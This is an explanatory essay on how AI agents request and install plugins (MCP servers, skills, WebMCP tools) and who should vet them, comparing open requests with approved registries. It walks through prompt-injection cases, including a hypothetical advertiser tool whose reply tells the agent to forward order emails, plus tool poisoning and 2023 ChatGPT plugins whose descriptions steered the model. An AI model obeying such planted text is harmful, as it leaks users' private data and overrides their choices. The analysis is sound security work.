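# Who may answer an AI agent's request for a plugin, and how much authority the plugin should get

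## What a plugin request is and what can go wrong with the answer

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in steps, such as opening a web page, running a search or filling in a form, with each result used to choose the next step. The model only produces text, so the agent acts through tools, which are functions that the surrounding program runs when the model's output calls for them. Some tools are built into the agent, and others come from plugins, meaning any outside components that give an agent a new ability. At first a person usually picked the plugins before the work began. Agents now increasingly look for them in the middle of a task, and the offers may come from a company's own catalogue, a public index, a web page or an unknown publisher. Somebody then has to decide who may answer an agent's request for a plugin and what the chosen plugin may do.

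Two common forms of plugin are skills and MCP servers. A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads and follows. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* compares it to an onboarding guide for a new employee. An MCP server is a program that supplies tools or data to an agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the common standard for such connections. The server may run on the user's computer or on someone else's. In Model Context Protocol's example, Visual Studio Code, a code editor, can connect both to a local server that handles files and to a remote one at Sentry, an error-tracking service.

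The client is the application that runs the agent and connects it to plugins. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides that role between a "host" and the several clients it creates. In this design, the host keeps the full conversation, enforces permissions and handles the user's consent, while a server should receive only the information it needs.

### Chosen in advance, or requested during the task

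When a developer chooses a plugin in advance, there is time to examine it. According to Microsoft, the developer of a Microsoft 365 Copilot agent copies the server's list of tools into the agent's package, which a store then validates. Any later change to a tool takes days or weeks to reach users, because the developer has to publish the agent again. Microsoft is now introducing a looser arrangement. The platform fetches the list from the server in each session, compares it with the last known list, and runs automatic classifiers over every new or altered tool before activating it. Even in this arrangement, someone has chosen the server in advance, and only its tools vary.

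In a plugin request, the agent, or the program running it, asks what plugins are available for a task. Whoever supplies one in reply is the answerer, which may be a party that nobody on the user's side had considered before the request.

The main reason to work this way is scale. A developer who connects tools by hand ends up with dozens, according to Microsoft's *Introducing the Agentic Resource Discovery specification*, while hundreds of thousands exist. *Agentic Resource Discovery Specification* (Bu, Courtney and colleagues, 2026) points out that loading all their descriptions into the model's context, the text it works from, does not scale either, and moves the search outside the model. Products already do this. In June GitHub (2026) released agent finder, which lets its Copilot assistant search an index for whatever a task needs.

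Take a shopping agent as the running example. Its user is signed in to an online shop, has a pair of boots in the basket, and asks the agent to find a coupon before paying. The agent can reach the shop account, the delivery address and a saved card. The user has also connected a mailbox, so that the agent can file receipts. It has no coupon tool, so it asks for one, and four offers come back:

- The shop's own page offers a tool that checks a code against the basket. (WebMCP, a draft browser interface, lets web pages offer tools in this way.)
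- An advertising script on that same page offers a tool that promises the best code from any source.
- A public registry, which is a searchable index of plugins, returns an MCP server for comparing coupons.
- An unknown site offers a skill with a script that tries out codes at the checkout.

Any of the four may be honest, and the best coupon may well be the one on the unknown site.

### From the request to the returned output

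A client can disclose information about its user just by requesting a plugin. Under Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD), a draft protocol from a group that includes Microsoft, Google, GoDaddy and Hugging Face, the client sends a search service a description of its need in ordinary language, with optional filters such as one for MCP servers only. The client sends even a revealing request, such as "a coupon for hiking boots at this shop", before anyone has vetted the recipient. It may not even know who all the recipients are, because the default setting in the draft by Bu and colleagues lets a registry pass the query on to other registries and merge their results with its own. A client that wants to pick the registries itself has to ask for referrals instead.

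An offer is mostly text written by the answerer. An MCP tool reaches the client as a tool description, which gives its name, what it does and the input format it expects. An ARD entry also includes the publisher's identifier and, optionally, a few sample queries that the tool is supposed to serve. Registries use those queries to compute the ranking, so a publisher can influence its own offer's score. The score runs from 0 to 100 and measures only relevance. Bu and colleagues forbid clients to treat it as a rating of trust or safety. This rule is sensible, but a model that sees "95" beside one offer and "60" beside another may not follow it.

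The model or the user then chooses among the answers. In MCP, the client merges the tools of all connected servers into one list, and the model picks from it by reading the descriptions. Names are a weak guide, because Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires a name to be unique only within one server, so two servers may each offer a tool named "search". A server can also attach hints to a tool, for example that it only reads data. Clients must treat these hints as untrusted unless the server is trusted, because a server can declare a tool read-only and still delete the user's files, as Model Context Protocol (2026) explains in a post. GitHub's agent finder returns ranked matches without silently connecting any of them, which leaves the last step to the user.

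Plugins load in different ways. With a remote MCP server, only the tool descriptions enter the model's context, whereas a local server is a program that the client starts on the user's machine. With skills, the model first sees the name and description of every one installed, then reads the full instructions when a skill looks relevant and opens further files as it needs them. But the agent can run a skill's scripts without the model ever reading them. This is efficient, as Anthropic says, but it means that the shopping agent could read every instruction in the coupon skill and still not know what its script does at the checkout. Anthropic advises installing skills only from trusted sources and auditing any others thoroughly, with particular attention to code dependencies and instructions to contact outside servers. In the middle of a purchase, the agent is usually the only one available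 to do that audit.

During a call, the model fills in the input fields and the client sends them to the plugin. The server cannot read the conversation, but it defines the input format and so controls which inputs it requests. A coupon tool can make the customer's e-mail address a required field. A tool can also respond to a call by requiring more input before it finishes. Model Context Protocol gives the example of a weather tool that asks for the user's GitHub username. The same document recommends that clients show the user what they are about to send, to prevent leaks, and that a person always be able to refuse a call. A client can follow the standard without doing either.

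Another of its examples is a shop. One tool creates a basket and returns an identifier, which the model must pass in the next call to add an item. If the server does not authenticate its users, anyone who has the identifier can use the basket. MCP's designers wanted to prevent servers from seeing into one another, and servers cannot do so through their connections. But the model reads every tool's output and writes every tool's input, so it can copy a string from the shop's tool into the advertiser's. The separation between servers therefore depends partly on the model's judgement about what to copy.

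The last step is the returned output, which the client puts into the conversation for the model to use in its next step. The answerer controls every word of this output, which makes it a classic route for prompt injection, in which a model wrongly treats text from an outside source as an instruction. Language models follow instructions they find in content, and Model Context Protocol acknowledges that they cannot reliably tell the user's instructions from those an attacker has planted in a web page or an e-mail. A tool description can also carry such text, long before the tool is called. Injected instructions are harder to distinguish in a skill, because a skill consists of instructions that the model is supposed to follow. The sequence can start over at any time, because a server may notify the client that its tools have changed, and the client then typically fetches the new descriptions.

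Suppose the advertising script's tool returns a discount code with a note that the discount applies only to returning customers, so the agent should attach the last three order confirmations from the mailbox. The script has no access to the mailbox, but the agent does. If the agent complies, it becomes a confused deputy, a program led to use its own permissions on behalf of a party that lacks them, and the script gets the emails without breaking into anything. The programmer Simon Willison calls the conditions for such theft the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. Model Context Protocol reports that researchers have combined these conditions in practice, using a malicious calendar entry, an MCP server that read the calendar, and a tool that ran code on the user's computer. A coupon tool that is harmless in an agent with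 access only to a shopping basket can therefore be dangerous in one that can also read a mailbox, even though the tool's description is the same in both.

### Who may offer, which offer wins, and what the winner may do

A client can decide separately who may offer a plugin, which of the admitted offers the agent accepts, and what the accepted plugin may do. Discussions of plugin safety often conflate these decisions. Google's *Announcing the Agentic Resource Discovery specification* lists three questions of its own: where the right capability lives, which one to use, and how to verify that it is safe to connect to. "Safe to connect to" is too broad, because it can mean either that the publisher is who it claims to be or that the plugin cannot do much damage, and neither implies the other.

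Whether an answerer may offer anything commonly depends on origin or provenance. On the web, an origin is the scheme, host and port from which a browser loaded a page, such as "https", the shop's domain name and port 443. More loosely, a plugin's origin is the source to which someone traces it. Provenance is evidence of where a plugin came from, who published it and whether it has changed since. In the shopping example, the two can differ because a script that the shop includes in its page runs under the shop's origin, even if an advertising company wrote it.

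The last decision concerns the plugin's authority, which consists of the data it can reach and the actions it can take or cause the agent to take. The actions it can cause the agent to take are easy to overlook. The advertiser's tool could not open the mailbox itself, but it could cause the agent to open it, so counting only the tool's own permissions would have understated its authority.

A client can be strict about which plugins it admits and lax about how much authority they get, or the reverse. It might admit only plugins from publishers with verified identities, then give each one access to the whole shop account. Or it might accept a coupon tool from anyone, send it only the shop's name and the basket total, and discard any reply that is not a short code. The second client has much less information about who is answering, but it is arguably safer for this task. Choosing among the admitted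 plugins is a separate decision, because even a strict list of sources leaves the agent to pick from several legitimate tools of uneven quality.

In practice, whoever runs the search largely decides who may offer a plugin. "Whoever runs the discovery service controls the answer set," Microsoft writes, and it counts this as an advantage because a company can run a service that returns only what the company has vetted. Microsoft also says that ARD does not replace authorization or an organisation's own decisions about trust.

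### Agent Plugins 1.0.0

On 6 August 2026 a group of companies published Agent Plugins 1.0.0, a common package format for plugins. Vercel, a web-hosting company, started the proposal and developed it with Amazon Web Services, Anysphere (the maker of the code editor Cursor), GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Vercel's *Introducing Agent Plugins*. The steering committee began with maintainers from Amazon, Cursor, Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel, and Google joined on the day of publication. ChatGPT, Codex, Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Kiro and VS Code supported the format at launch.

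Developers could already reuse a skill or an MCP server in many clients, but each client expected a different folder layout, so developers kept several copies, and the copies fell out of sync. The new format solves this by making a plugin a directory with a standard layout. It has a short file named plugin.json, a folder for skills and a file that lists MCP servers, and a plugin can include skills, servers or both. Optional folders can hold extras for one particular client, which other clients ignore.

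The only required entries in plugin.json are the format version and the plugin's name. The author's name and web address are optional, and a client may not reject a package merely because the address is not recognisable. The shared part of the file has no field for a signature or a list of permissions. Agent Plugins requires clients to refuse any packaged file whose path leads outside the plugin's own directory, but it states that these rules do not sandbox a program once the client has started it, so a local server from a valid package can read whatever the client and the operating system allow.

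These omissions are deliberate. *From Skills and Tools to Portable Agent Plugins* (Kirschner, 2026), written for the steering committee, leaves discovery to catalogues and registries. It leaves installation, permissions, approval and sandboxing to each client, and trust to publishers, provenance systems and client policy. *Agent Plugins package your skills, tools, and more* (Hou, Wang and Blount, 2026) defends the omission by arguing that a code editor, a command-line program and a managed company platform have different obligations to their users.

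That is a fair reason to keep permissions out of a package format, but it means that the same folder may run freely in one client and under tight limits in another, and that a user's decision about it in the first client does not carry over to the second. GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* describes one way to fill this gap. Administrators can block particular plugins, restrict installation to marketplaces they manage, and approve MCP servers one by one, but these settings apply only to GitHub's clients. The Next Web's *OpenAI and four rivals just agreed on one standard for AI agents* reports a different complaint from the developer Dax Raad, who called the format "a thin standard" whose useful parts will end up in client-specific extensions anyway.

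Portability also helps dishonest publishers, who can now write one package for all of these clients. In the shopping example, the publisher in the registry and the unknown site could each ship a folder named "coupon-finder". Both packages would be valid, because the format restricts the length and spelling of a name but not who may use it.

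## The case for letting any source answer and leaving the check to the requester

Anyone can publish a web page or link to one without approval, and browsers make this tolerable by limiting what a page can do to the reader's machine. Similarly, any source could answer an agent's request for a plugin. Each answer would carry a label with its origin, and the requester would accept or refuse it. The requester is arguably the best judge because it can take into account the task and the data at stake. The people who approve a coupon tool for a catalogue cannot know that a particular user has also connected a mailbox.

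The argument from scale is harder to answer. A company may embed one shopping assistant in thousands of shops, each with its own partners, and it cannot keep a list of every origin whose tools are acceptable. Yoav Weiss, who deploys WebMCP on Shopify storefronts, mentions tools for browsing collections, searching the catalogue, managing orders and looking up a shop's policies. He expects more kinds of tools to follow, and very different ones outside commerce. His comment appears in W3C TAG's *Incubation* (2026), the public record of a review by the Technical Architecture Group (TAG) of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards. Weiss was arguing against fixing the possible actions in HTML in advance, but anyone who tried to approve tools one by one would face the same variety.

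Refusing a tool also has drawbacks. An agent that turns down a page's tools has to use the page's visible buttons and fields instead. In a benchmark that Idan Levin's company published, this took roughly 5 to 10 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) and 4 to 5 times as long. Levin adds that the agent also has to read more of the page's untrusted text, so refusing the tools may increase its exposure to prompt injection.

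A ban also may not stop anyone. Dominic Farolino of Google, one of WebMCP's two main contacts, warned in March that if browsers offered no way to list tools, developers would probably overwrite the browser's registration function with one that kept its own list. According to W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026), the minutes of the community group that drafts WebMCP, the group responded by putting off any allowlist of agents and choosing a single registry of tools, which agents other than the browser's own could also read. WebMCP's designers thus started close to the open position, and then had to decide how much of the checking a browser should do for the requester.

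### How a page offers tools through WebMCP

The Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP* describes a page that uses the interface as a kind of MCP server whose tools run in the page's own script. The page only loosely resembles an MCP server, since the interface covers only tool registration, and the TAG has asked whether there is time to rename WebMCP.

A page offers a tool by calling the function registerTool and supplying the tool's description and the code to run. Google Chrome Labs' *WebMCP* gives the example of a booking tool that requires a date, a time, a name and an e-mail address. When an agent fills these in, the page's code makes the booking. The shop's coupon tool would take a code and return the new basket total. Because the code runs inside the page, it acts with whatever login the user has there.

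Most commercial pages also contain frames, which display documents from other origins, such as a payment form or an advertisement. Browsers normally prevent documents from different origins from reading one another, so a frame needs permission from both sides before it can share tools:

- The page that embeds the frame must grant it the "tools" permission. Without the grant, the browser refuses both registerTool and getTools inside a frame from another origin, as a test on Searchfox, Mozilla's code-search site, checks.
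- The document that registers a tool can add an exposedTo list, which names the other origins that may see and call it. With no list, agents can see the tool, but documents from other origins cannot.

Developers must list each origin in exposedTo. The test in Searchfox's *Invalid origins in exposedTo array* requires browsers to reject the wildcard "*", which would allow every origin, and unencrypted addresses, except those on the developer's own machine. Chrome for Developers (2026) advises sites to expose a tool only to origins with which they would share the underlying data. Even a tool that only reads a customer's favourite products reveals something about the customer.

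Two kinds of agent use the result. The browser's agent, which is built into the browser or added as an extension, gets the tools from the browser. An in-page agent, such as a shop's own assistant, is ordinary script and has to call getTools. That call returns each tool's name, description, input format and origin, and the agent can then run a tool with executeTool.

A tool may also carry hints. Chrome's guidance describes one for tools that change nothing, one for actions with serious or irreversible effects, such as a money transfer, and one for output that includes text from outside the site. The group had trouble defining the hint for serious actions. Johann Hofmann said in May that drafting an e-mail is reversible and sending it is not, but he was unsure how to classify a calendar invitation that goes to other people. He also said the hints were not meant for the model. A browser that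 does not trust its model could use them to hide certain tools from it. This design is sensible because a fixed rule does the filtering, but, as with MCP's hints, it works only if pages label their tools honestly.

The browser discards a page's tools when the user moves to another page, though W3C's minutes of 25 June show the group still investigating whether some should persist. A page can also withdraw a tool at any time and register another under the same name. In Chrome's integration with Gemini, according to Khushal Sagar, the model receives the current list of tools at every step of its planning. A requester that checks tools therefore has to keep checking them. The browser gives some protection against swapped tools, since a test on Searchfox requires that an agent's call to an old tool not reach its replacement.

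### The getTools dispute

On 16 April 2026, the group first discussed who may see whose tools, under an issue Weiss had filed about protecting a page's tools from third-party scripts. The discussion was mostly about frames. (A script that the page includes directly runs under the page's own origin, so a list of origins cannot single it out.) Farolino proposed a model based on postMessage, the browser function that documents from different origins use to send each other messages. He left open who should see a tool by default and whether a page should be able to restrict the exposedTo lists of the frames inside it.

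Hofmann wanted new tools hidden by default from both the embedding page and the agent. He imagined a hostile page that loads a bank's site in a frame and plants text to persuade the agent to call the bank's transaction tools. Farolino answered that an agent is an extension of the user, and that an attacker who can trick a user into pressing the same buttons can already carry out this attack. He hoped that sites with sensitive tools would be more careful about who may embed them. According to W3C's minutes, Hofmann replied, "Why not go with safe defaults?" Benjamin VanderSloot worried that online code examples would often include the unsafe setting and that developers would copy it.

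Weiss also wanted safe defaults, but he thought agents should see a new tool by default and other origins should not. The group resolved to specify exposure to origins at registration, through exposedTo, together with the permission policy. Chrome's current default is the one Weiss described, so Hofmann got only half of what he asked for. The group did not give pages a way to restrict their frames' lists. Weiss saw no immediate use for one, though he wanted to be able to add it later. Hofmann was more concerned, because a frame's tool could be helpful at first and later feed harmful text to the page's agent.

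The April decision protected tool providers from unwanted callers, but didn't protect callers from unwanted tools. Mozilla's *[wpt-sync] Sync PR 59599* describes Farolino's first implementation, in which the exposedTo lists alone determined what getTools returned. Suppose that victim.example and evil.example are in the same page and both have the "tools" permission. If evil.example includes victim.example in its exposedTo list, victim.example's next getTools call returns evil.example's tool, even though victim.example never requested tools from that origin. Victim.example's developers may not know that the frame exists, since an advertising frame can load further frames and pass the permission on to them.

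On 14 May, Reilly Grant asked whether in-page agents should have to opt in to tools from other origins, since some might be malicious. Farolino preferred to follow postMessage by having the browser report who had registered each tool and leaving the filtering to the caller. Grant agreed, and the group resolved that getTools would return one flat list of tools with their sources, according to W3C's minutes.

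With postMessage, any document that holds a reference to another window can send it a message. The browser attaches the sender's origin, and the recipient is supposed to check it before acting. Web developers have worked with this rule for years, which is a fair argument for reusing it. The comparison is weaker for tools because a language model may follow instructions planted in an unexpected tool's description, while code that receives an unexpected message usually ignores anything that isn't in the format it looks for. A developer who forgets to check origins before passing the list of tools to the model has therefore already exposed it to the attacker's text.

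Some web security specialists whom the designers consulted wanted the browser to enforce the check. They proposed that callers must name the origins from which they want tools. GetTools would then return the intersection of two sets, the tools exposed to the caller and the tools from origins the caller had asked for. This clashed with a plan to let exposedTo accept the wildcard, and the designers considered three ways to fit the two together:

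- **Safe defaults with wildcards.** Each side shares only within its own origin unless it says otherwise, and either side may write "*" to offer tools to everyone or accept them from anyone. This suits the most uses. Its weakness is that a single copied character brings back the original problem.
- **Safe defaults without wildcards.** Each side must name the other explicitly. This is the most secure arrangement, but the parties have to learn each other's origins first, probably through postMessage, and makers of agents would probably have to ship fixed lists. That is tedious, and it might seriously hurt adoption among agents that companies embed on thousands of sites.
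- **Strict offers, open requests.** Those who offer tools must name their audience, while getTools returns everything on offer by default and the caller vets it. Existing code would need few changes, but callers would be no safer than they are with postMessage.

The engineer who drew up these options preferred the wildcards, reasoning that they are safe by default and let anyone who wants openness choose it.

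The browser tests now include the intersection rule. GetTools takes a list called fromOrigins, and a test in Mozilla's *[wpt-sync] Sync PR 60693* requires it to filter other origins' tools by that list while keeping the caller's own. The call fails if the list includes an insecure origin. Chrome, Firefox and Safari all failed the filtering test in Mozilla's run, so the tests included the rule before those browsers did. Searchfox's *WebMCP Simple Cross-Origin Exposure to Child* tests both halves of the rule together. A frame can see and run a page's tool only if the page exposes the tool to the frame and the frame asks for tools from the page's origin. If the page exposes the tool to a third origin instead, the frame gets an empty list. Since exposedTo still rejected the wildcard in late November, the result is closest to safe defaults without wildcards, at least for those who offer tools.

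How much work this takes depends on who keeps the lists. Each shop knows which frames it has put in its own pages, so it could give that list to an embedded assistant, whose maker cannot know every shop's partners. A coupon widget, however, must name every shop that embeds it. It could ask the surrounding page for its origin and then register its tool for that origin. Doing this automatically for any page would have the same effect as the wildcard, though the shop would still have to ask for the widget's tools. The adoption argument therefore seems weaker for requesters, who only have to list the partners they use.

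### The rule applied to the coupon search

Suppose the shop runs its own assistant in the page at shop.example. The page also contains frames from a coupon partner, an advertiser and a payment company, and the shop has given all of them the "tools" permission. The assistant calls getTools to request tools from the coupon partner and the payment company.

| Origin | Tool | Exposed to the shop? | Did the shop ask for this origin? | Result |
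|---|---|---|---|---|
| shop.example | Checks a code against the basket | Same origin | Same origin | Listed |
| coupons.example | Finds codes for this shop | Yes | Yes | Listed |
| ads.example | Promises the best code from any source | Yes | No | Left out |
| pay.example | Applies the customer's store credit | No | Yes | Left out |

Under the first implementation, the list would also have included the advertiser's tool, and the assistant's model would have read the tool's promise of the best code. The intersection rule removes the tool without anyone having to judge whether it is malicious. The rule also protects the payment company, which has not agreed to let the shop's assistant spend its customers' credit. But it does not vet the coupon partner's tool. Once the shop has asked for the partner's origin, any tool the partner exposes will appear in the list.

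In the original example, the advertiser's code was a script in the shop's own page, so its tool would count as the shop's and pass the filter automatically. This raises the question of what a verified origin proves. The MCP server from the public registry and the skill from the unknown site do not go through WebMCP, so the client needs another rule for them.

The user's own agent, unlike the shop's assistant, has access to the mailbox. If it is the browser's agent, it does not depend on the shop's call to getTools. Grant observed in May that the opt-in question did not arise for such agents. Tools are visible to agents by default, so the advertiser's tool can still reach the user's agent even though it is now hidden from the shop's assistant. The maker of the user's agent has to add its own filter. The browser's rule currently helps the shop's assistant more than the user's agent, although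 the user's agent has more access to the user's data.

### Where the W3C review stands

WebMCP is still a draft. According to W3C's minutes, the community group approved its explainer and its security and privacy material on 11 June. Two weeks later, the group asked the TAG and W3C's privacy and security groups for reviews. None of the three had officially responded by 20 August, though W3C's minutes mention a draft threat model. The community group also began to move the work into a formal working group.

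On 26 October the TAG published interim comments, which it said were not a resolution. It saw value in giving agents a structured list of tools, but wanted the group to address some concerns before WebMCP ships. One was that users might not know which tools a page offers, or whether it offers any, without asking the agent. This matters for leaving the check to the requester, because a user can see a suspicious button and decide not to press it, but has to rely on the agent to describe an invisible tool. The agent may already have read the tool's description by then.

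The TAG also plans a separate document on agents that browse the web, covering security, privacy and the delegation of a user's identity. WebKit, the project behind Safari's engine, opposes WebMCP, while Mozilla has been negotiating changes with WebMCP's designers. Google and Microsoft are running trials. Chromium's *Intent to Experiment* (2026) announced Chrome's trial in May, and Microsoft's *Expose site actions to AI agents with WebMCP* (2026), dated 2 December, still directs live sites to a trial. Farolino told the TAG in August that developers had registered tools through script about 172 million times in Chrome's trial. That figure presumably counts a tool again each time its page loads, but it means the defaults already matter to real sites.

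At the TAG's August meeting with the designers, Farolino and Matthew Atkinson, one of the reviewers, disagreed about where the check belongs. Farolino argued that agents already use the web and can already mix data from different sites or type personal details into the wrong form. He said that no web interface can stop an agent from reading the user's e-mail and pasting it into another site, so the real protection has to come from the agent and the software around it. Atkinson accepted part of this but thought that adding agents to the web platform before these problems are solved would make matters worse, because new features should improve on the present situation.

 

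The two points are compatible. As Farolino argues, the requester must do some checking under any design, because only the agent's side knows that a mailbox is connected. Atkinson's objection still holds because WebMCP does not supply most of that check. It gives the requester an origin, a description and some hints, and it lets in-page agents filter by origin. Whoever builds the browser's own agent must still decide what it should do with an unfamiliar origin.

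## The case for letting only approved sources answer

An agent can deal with an unfamiliar origin by refusing it. On this view, the agent should request plugins only from sources that someone accountable has approved and can remove, such as a company's own list, a reviewed marketplace or a curated registry. The unknown site with the coupon skill then can't make an offer, even if its coupon is good.

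An agent in the middle of a purchase can find out little about a plugin, because it has only a few seconds and some text that the answerer wrote. A reviewer who looks at the plugin beforehand can read its code, run it on a test account and write to the publisher if something seems odd. If a coupon server later steals one customer's address, a gatekeeper can delist the server for everyone who searches there, whereas in an open system every other agent has to discover the problem for itself.

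An approved list also takes effect earlier than a check by the requester, which happens only after the model has read an offer. If the search covers only approved plugins, the model never reads offers from unapproved sources. The query also goes to a recipient that the user or company has chosen, which limits what the request reveals, provided that the recipient does not pass it on.

Approval narrows the set of plugins a requester can choose from, but the requester still makes the choice. It can, for example, turn down an approved coupon tool because the user has connected a mailbox. Supporters of open answers are right that the requester knows the task best, and approval still lets it use that knowledge.

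### How an approved source answers during a task

A plugin can be approved in advance but installed only when it is needed. Docker, a company whose software runs programs in isolated containers, keeps a catalogue of MCP servers and provides a gateway program between the agent and those servers. Docker's *Dynamic MCP* describes how an agent can search the catalogue with a tool named mcp-find and load a server into the current session with mcp-add. If a user asks which servers work with SQL databases, the model writes its own search, and Docker's toolkit installs and runs whichever server the user then asks it to add. Nobody can predict what the model will search for, but the search can only return servers that somebody has put in the catalogue.

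A company can narrow the search further with its own catalogue, which is then the only one mcp-find searches, according to Docker. The company can choose from the 300 or more servers in Docker's catalogue, add private ones and control which versions its staff use.

Docker's *MCP Catalog Tool* describes a related feature that keeps each server off, and its tools hidden, until the agent enables it. In a sample configuration, Docker instructs the agent to enable only the servers a task needs and to disable them afterwards. A model may ignore these instructions, so they give weaker protection than the catalogue's limits.

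If the shopping agent searched a catalogue with one reviewed coupon server, it would get that server or nothing. If it got nothing, the customer would pay full price or use the shop's own page instead.

### What the official MCP Registry checks

The official MCP Registry approves much less than its name might suggest. Its backers include Anthropic, GitHub, Microsoft and PulseMCP, which runs a directory of MCP servers. According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, the registry is a central store of metadata about public servers and is still in preview. The servers' code stays elsewhere, usually in a package registry such as npm.

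The main thing it checks is the publisher's name. Model Context Protocol sets out three ways to prove a right to one:

- **A GitHub account.** A publisher who logs in through GitHub may use names that begin with that account, such as "io.github.alice/weather-server". Only an owner of a GitHub organisation may publish under the organisation's name. Ordinary members could once do so too, and could therefore overwrite its servers.
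- **A domain record.** The publisher creates a pair of keys, puts the public key in the domain's DNS settings and signs a timestamp with the private key at login. The registry compares the two.
- **A file on the domain.** The procedure is the same, except that the public key is in a file at a fixed address on the website. The registry fetches the file from its own servers and does not follow redirects.

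Domain names appear in reverse, so the owner of coupons.example could publish "example.coupons/finder". A rival could do so only if it controlled the domain or held a private key that matched one of the domain's records. The registry tries every valid key in those records, so if a company forgets to delete an old one, anyone who still has the matching private key can publish under the company's name. The rightful owner of coupons.example could still publish a server that steals addresses.

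Someone other than the registry has to examine a plugin's code. Socket, a security company, quotes Antanavicius, who worked on the registry, as saying it would leave source code to the package registries at first. The project also postponed code scanning and defences against tool poisoning, which means hiding harmful instructions in a tool's description.

The registry can remove a server, but Model Context Protocol's *Moderation policy* calls the registry "quite permissive" and limits removals to illegal content, malware, spam and completely broken servers. Model Context Protocol says anyone who finds a malicious server should report it to the package registry and then open an issue on GitHub. A removed entry typically gets the status "deleted". Model Context Protocol says services that copy the registry's data may then want to drop the entry, so a removal from the registry does not automatically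 remove the server from those services.

The official registry is therefore more a source of information for gatekeepers than a gatekeeper itself. Model Context Protocol (2025) described it at launch as a place for "self-reported information" on which marketplaces and private company registries would build. These sub-registries can set their own moderation rules and add user ratings, download counts and scan results to each entry. But an entry may appear more trustworthy just because a respectable marketplace has copied it. NHIMG, a group that works on the identities of machines and software, warns against letting copied metadata become "an unreviewed source of identity truth".

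In the coupon search, the server from the public registry has a verified name, but perhaps nobody except its author has read its code. A client that searches the official registry directly comes close to the open position, but adds a check on names.

### Marketplaces and company lists

A marketplace can look for malware and test whether a plugin works, but it doesn't know which accounts each customer's agents can reach. A company that keeps its own allowlist, a list of the only plugins its agents may use, can find this out. It could approve a coupon plugin for agents that buy office supplies and refuse it for agents that read mail. The company also has a stronger reason to be careful than the marketplace does, because it suffers the loss if it approves a bad plugin.

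These advantages depend on having staff to maintain the list, which an individual shopper doesn't have. The maker of the shopping agent has to approve sources instead, usually by running a marketplace or relying on someone else's.

Approval means different things in different marketplaces. OpenClaw, an open-source agent with its own plugin hub, publishes security reports on plugins. One report rates a plugin benign but adds that the rating does not guarantee the plugin is free of risk, and advises users to review the access it requests. This caveat is honest, but it leaves part of the check to the requester, who wanted a gatekeeper to do it.

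### The ChatGPT plugin store of 2023

OpenAI began supporting plugins in ChatGPT in March 2023 and reviewed them before listing them in its store. Each plugin had a file called a manifest, which gave its name, its login method, a contact address and two descriptions, one for people and one for the model. A second file listed the web addresses that ChatGPT could call and the inputs each one accepted. The code ran on the developer's server. Once a user had enabled a plugin, the model used the plugin's description to decide when to call it, as models do with MCP tools.

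The store had sensible rules. Plugins had to use encrypted connections and ask for confirmation before making requests that might change a user's data. ChatGPT would contact only the plugin's own domain, and OpenAI said it would remove plugins that changed.

In *LLM Platform Security*, Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner (2023) tested how well this worked. They listed possible attacks, downloaded the files of 268 plugins in the store on 6 June 2023, and looked for signs of each attack. They also examined a few later plugins. They installed and tried any plugin that looked risky.

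A more careful reviewer could have caught some of the plugin problems by comparing files. Two plugins, Upskillr and Scraper, each appeared twice with identical code. One copy of Upskillr came from upskillr.ai and the other from an unrelated domain whose server did not respond. Other problems were in the plugins' descriptions. The description of AMZPRO, which helps people write product descriptions for Amazon, instructed ChatGPT to reply in English. ChatGPT did so for the whole session, even if the user wrote in another language and never used the plugin. Lexi Shopper's description mentioned Amazon, and the plugin received shopping requests from users who hadn't asked for a third-party service.

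Other plugins were risky because of the service they offered. ChatSSHPlug, which manages remote computers, asked users for a password or private key. PDF Exporter turned conversations into documents, so it received the whole conversation, which included login details in the researchers' test. Its privacy policy said it collected no personal information. A reviewer could reasonably approve both kinds of service, since some users want them, but approval would not make it safe to give them a password.

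The travel company Expedia is the most awkward case for gatekeeping, because it is the kind of well-known, accountable publisher that an approved list would admit first. Its plugin's description told ChatGPT to "ALWAYS" use the plugin for travel recommendations. When the researchers enabled it beside two competitors, ChatGPT sent their travel questions to Expedia without asking which plugin they preferred.

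Iqbal and colleagues caution that such risks may be unintended results of bugs or poor design. The researchers reported the issues to OpenAI, which replied that these posed no security risk to its platform. At least one plugin company also reported a problem that only OpenAI could fix, but OpenAI did not fix it.

Much of this evidence counts against careless gatekeeping more than against gatekeeping itself, because duplicate files are easy to spot. OpenAI's answer is a bigger problem for the case for approved sources, which relies on a gatekeeper that acts on warnings. OpenAI could have removed any of these plugins but did not think it necessary. Its review also had a structural weakness, because developers could change the code on their own servers without OpenAI seeing it. Iqbal and colleagues suggested that platforms host the code themselves so they can review every update. They also recommended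 permissions and isolation between plugins, which would limit the damage from a bad approval.

OpenAI retired these plugins in 2024. By 2026 it had published a guide to building MCP servers for ChatGPT apps, cited in *Agent Smith in Action* (2026), a security analysis of MCP tools. Like those plugins, a remote MCP server runs on its publisher's machines, so the new format does not by itself prevent unseen changes.

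### Commercial power and slow coverage

Whoever admits plugins can also favour some of them. Iqbal and colleagues list the platform itself as a possible attacker that could answer a request the user meant for a plugin, or divert it to a different plugin, much as search engines and online marketplaces promote their own offers. They describe this as a possibility and do not accuse OpenAI of it. In the coupon search, a marketplace that earns a commission from one coupon company would have a reason to delay its rivals' applications or rank them lower.

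Supporters can reply that many gatekeepers can coexist. Because the sub-registries share an upstream source, a user who distrusts one can move to another and still have most of the plugins. This depends on whether the client lets the user choose. If the maker of the shopping agent has fixed the registry, a dissatisfied customer has to change agents. Competition also works better against outright exclusion, which a publisher will notice and complain about, than against a quiet drop in the rankings.

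Approved lists also leave out many servers. In March 2025, according to the survey *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), Anthropic's official collection had 320 servers, while MCP.so, the largest open directory, had 4,774. Docker's catalogue had just over 270 curated servers when Docker announced its search feature, and it has since grown to only a little over 300. The set available through Docker's catalogue tool changes only when Docker releases a new version of its agent, so it will not include a coupon site that opened last week.

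A company can add a missing server to its own catalogue, which helps with tools its staff need every day but not with an obscure tool that someone needs once, in the middle of a task. Searching on demand is most useful in the second case. How much this limitation matters depends on how many of the excluded plugins are any good, since open directories also contain a lot of junk.

### DeepSeek's planned marketplace

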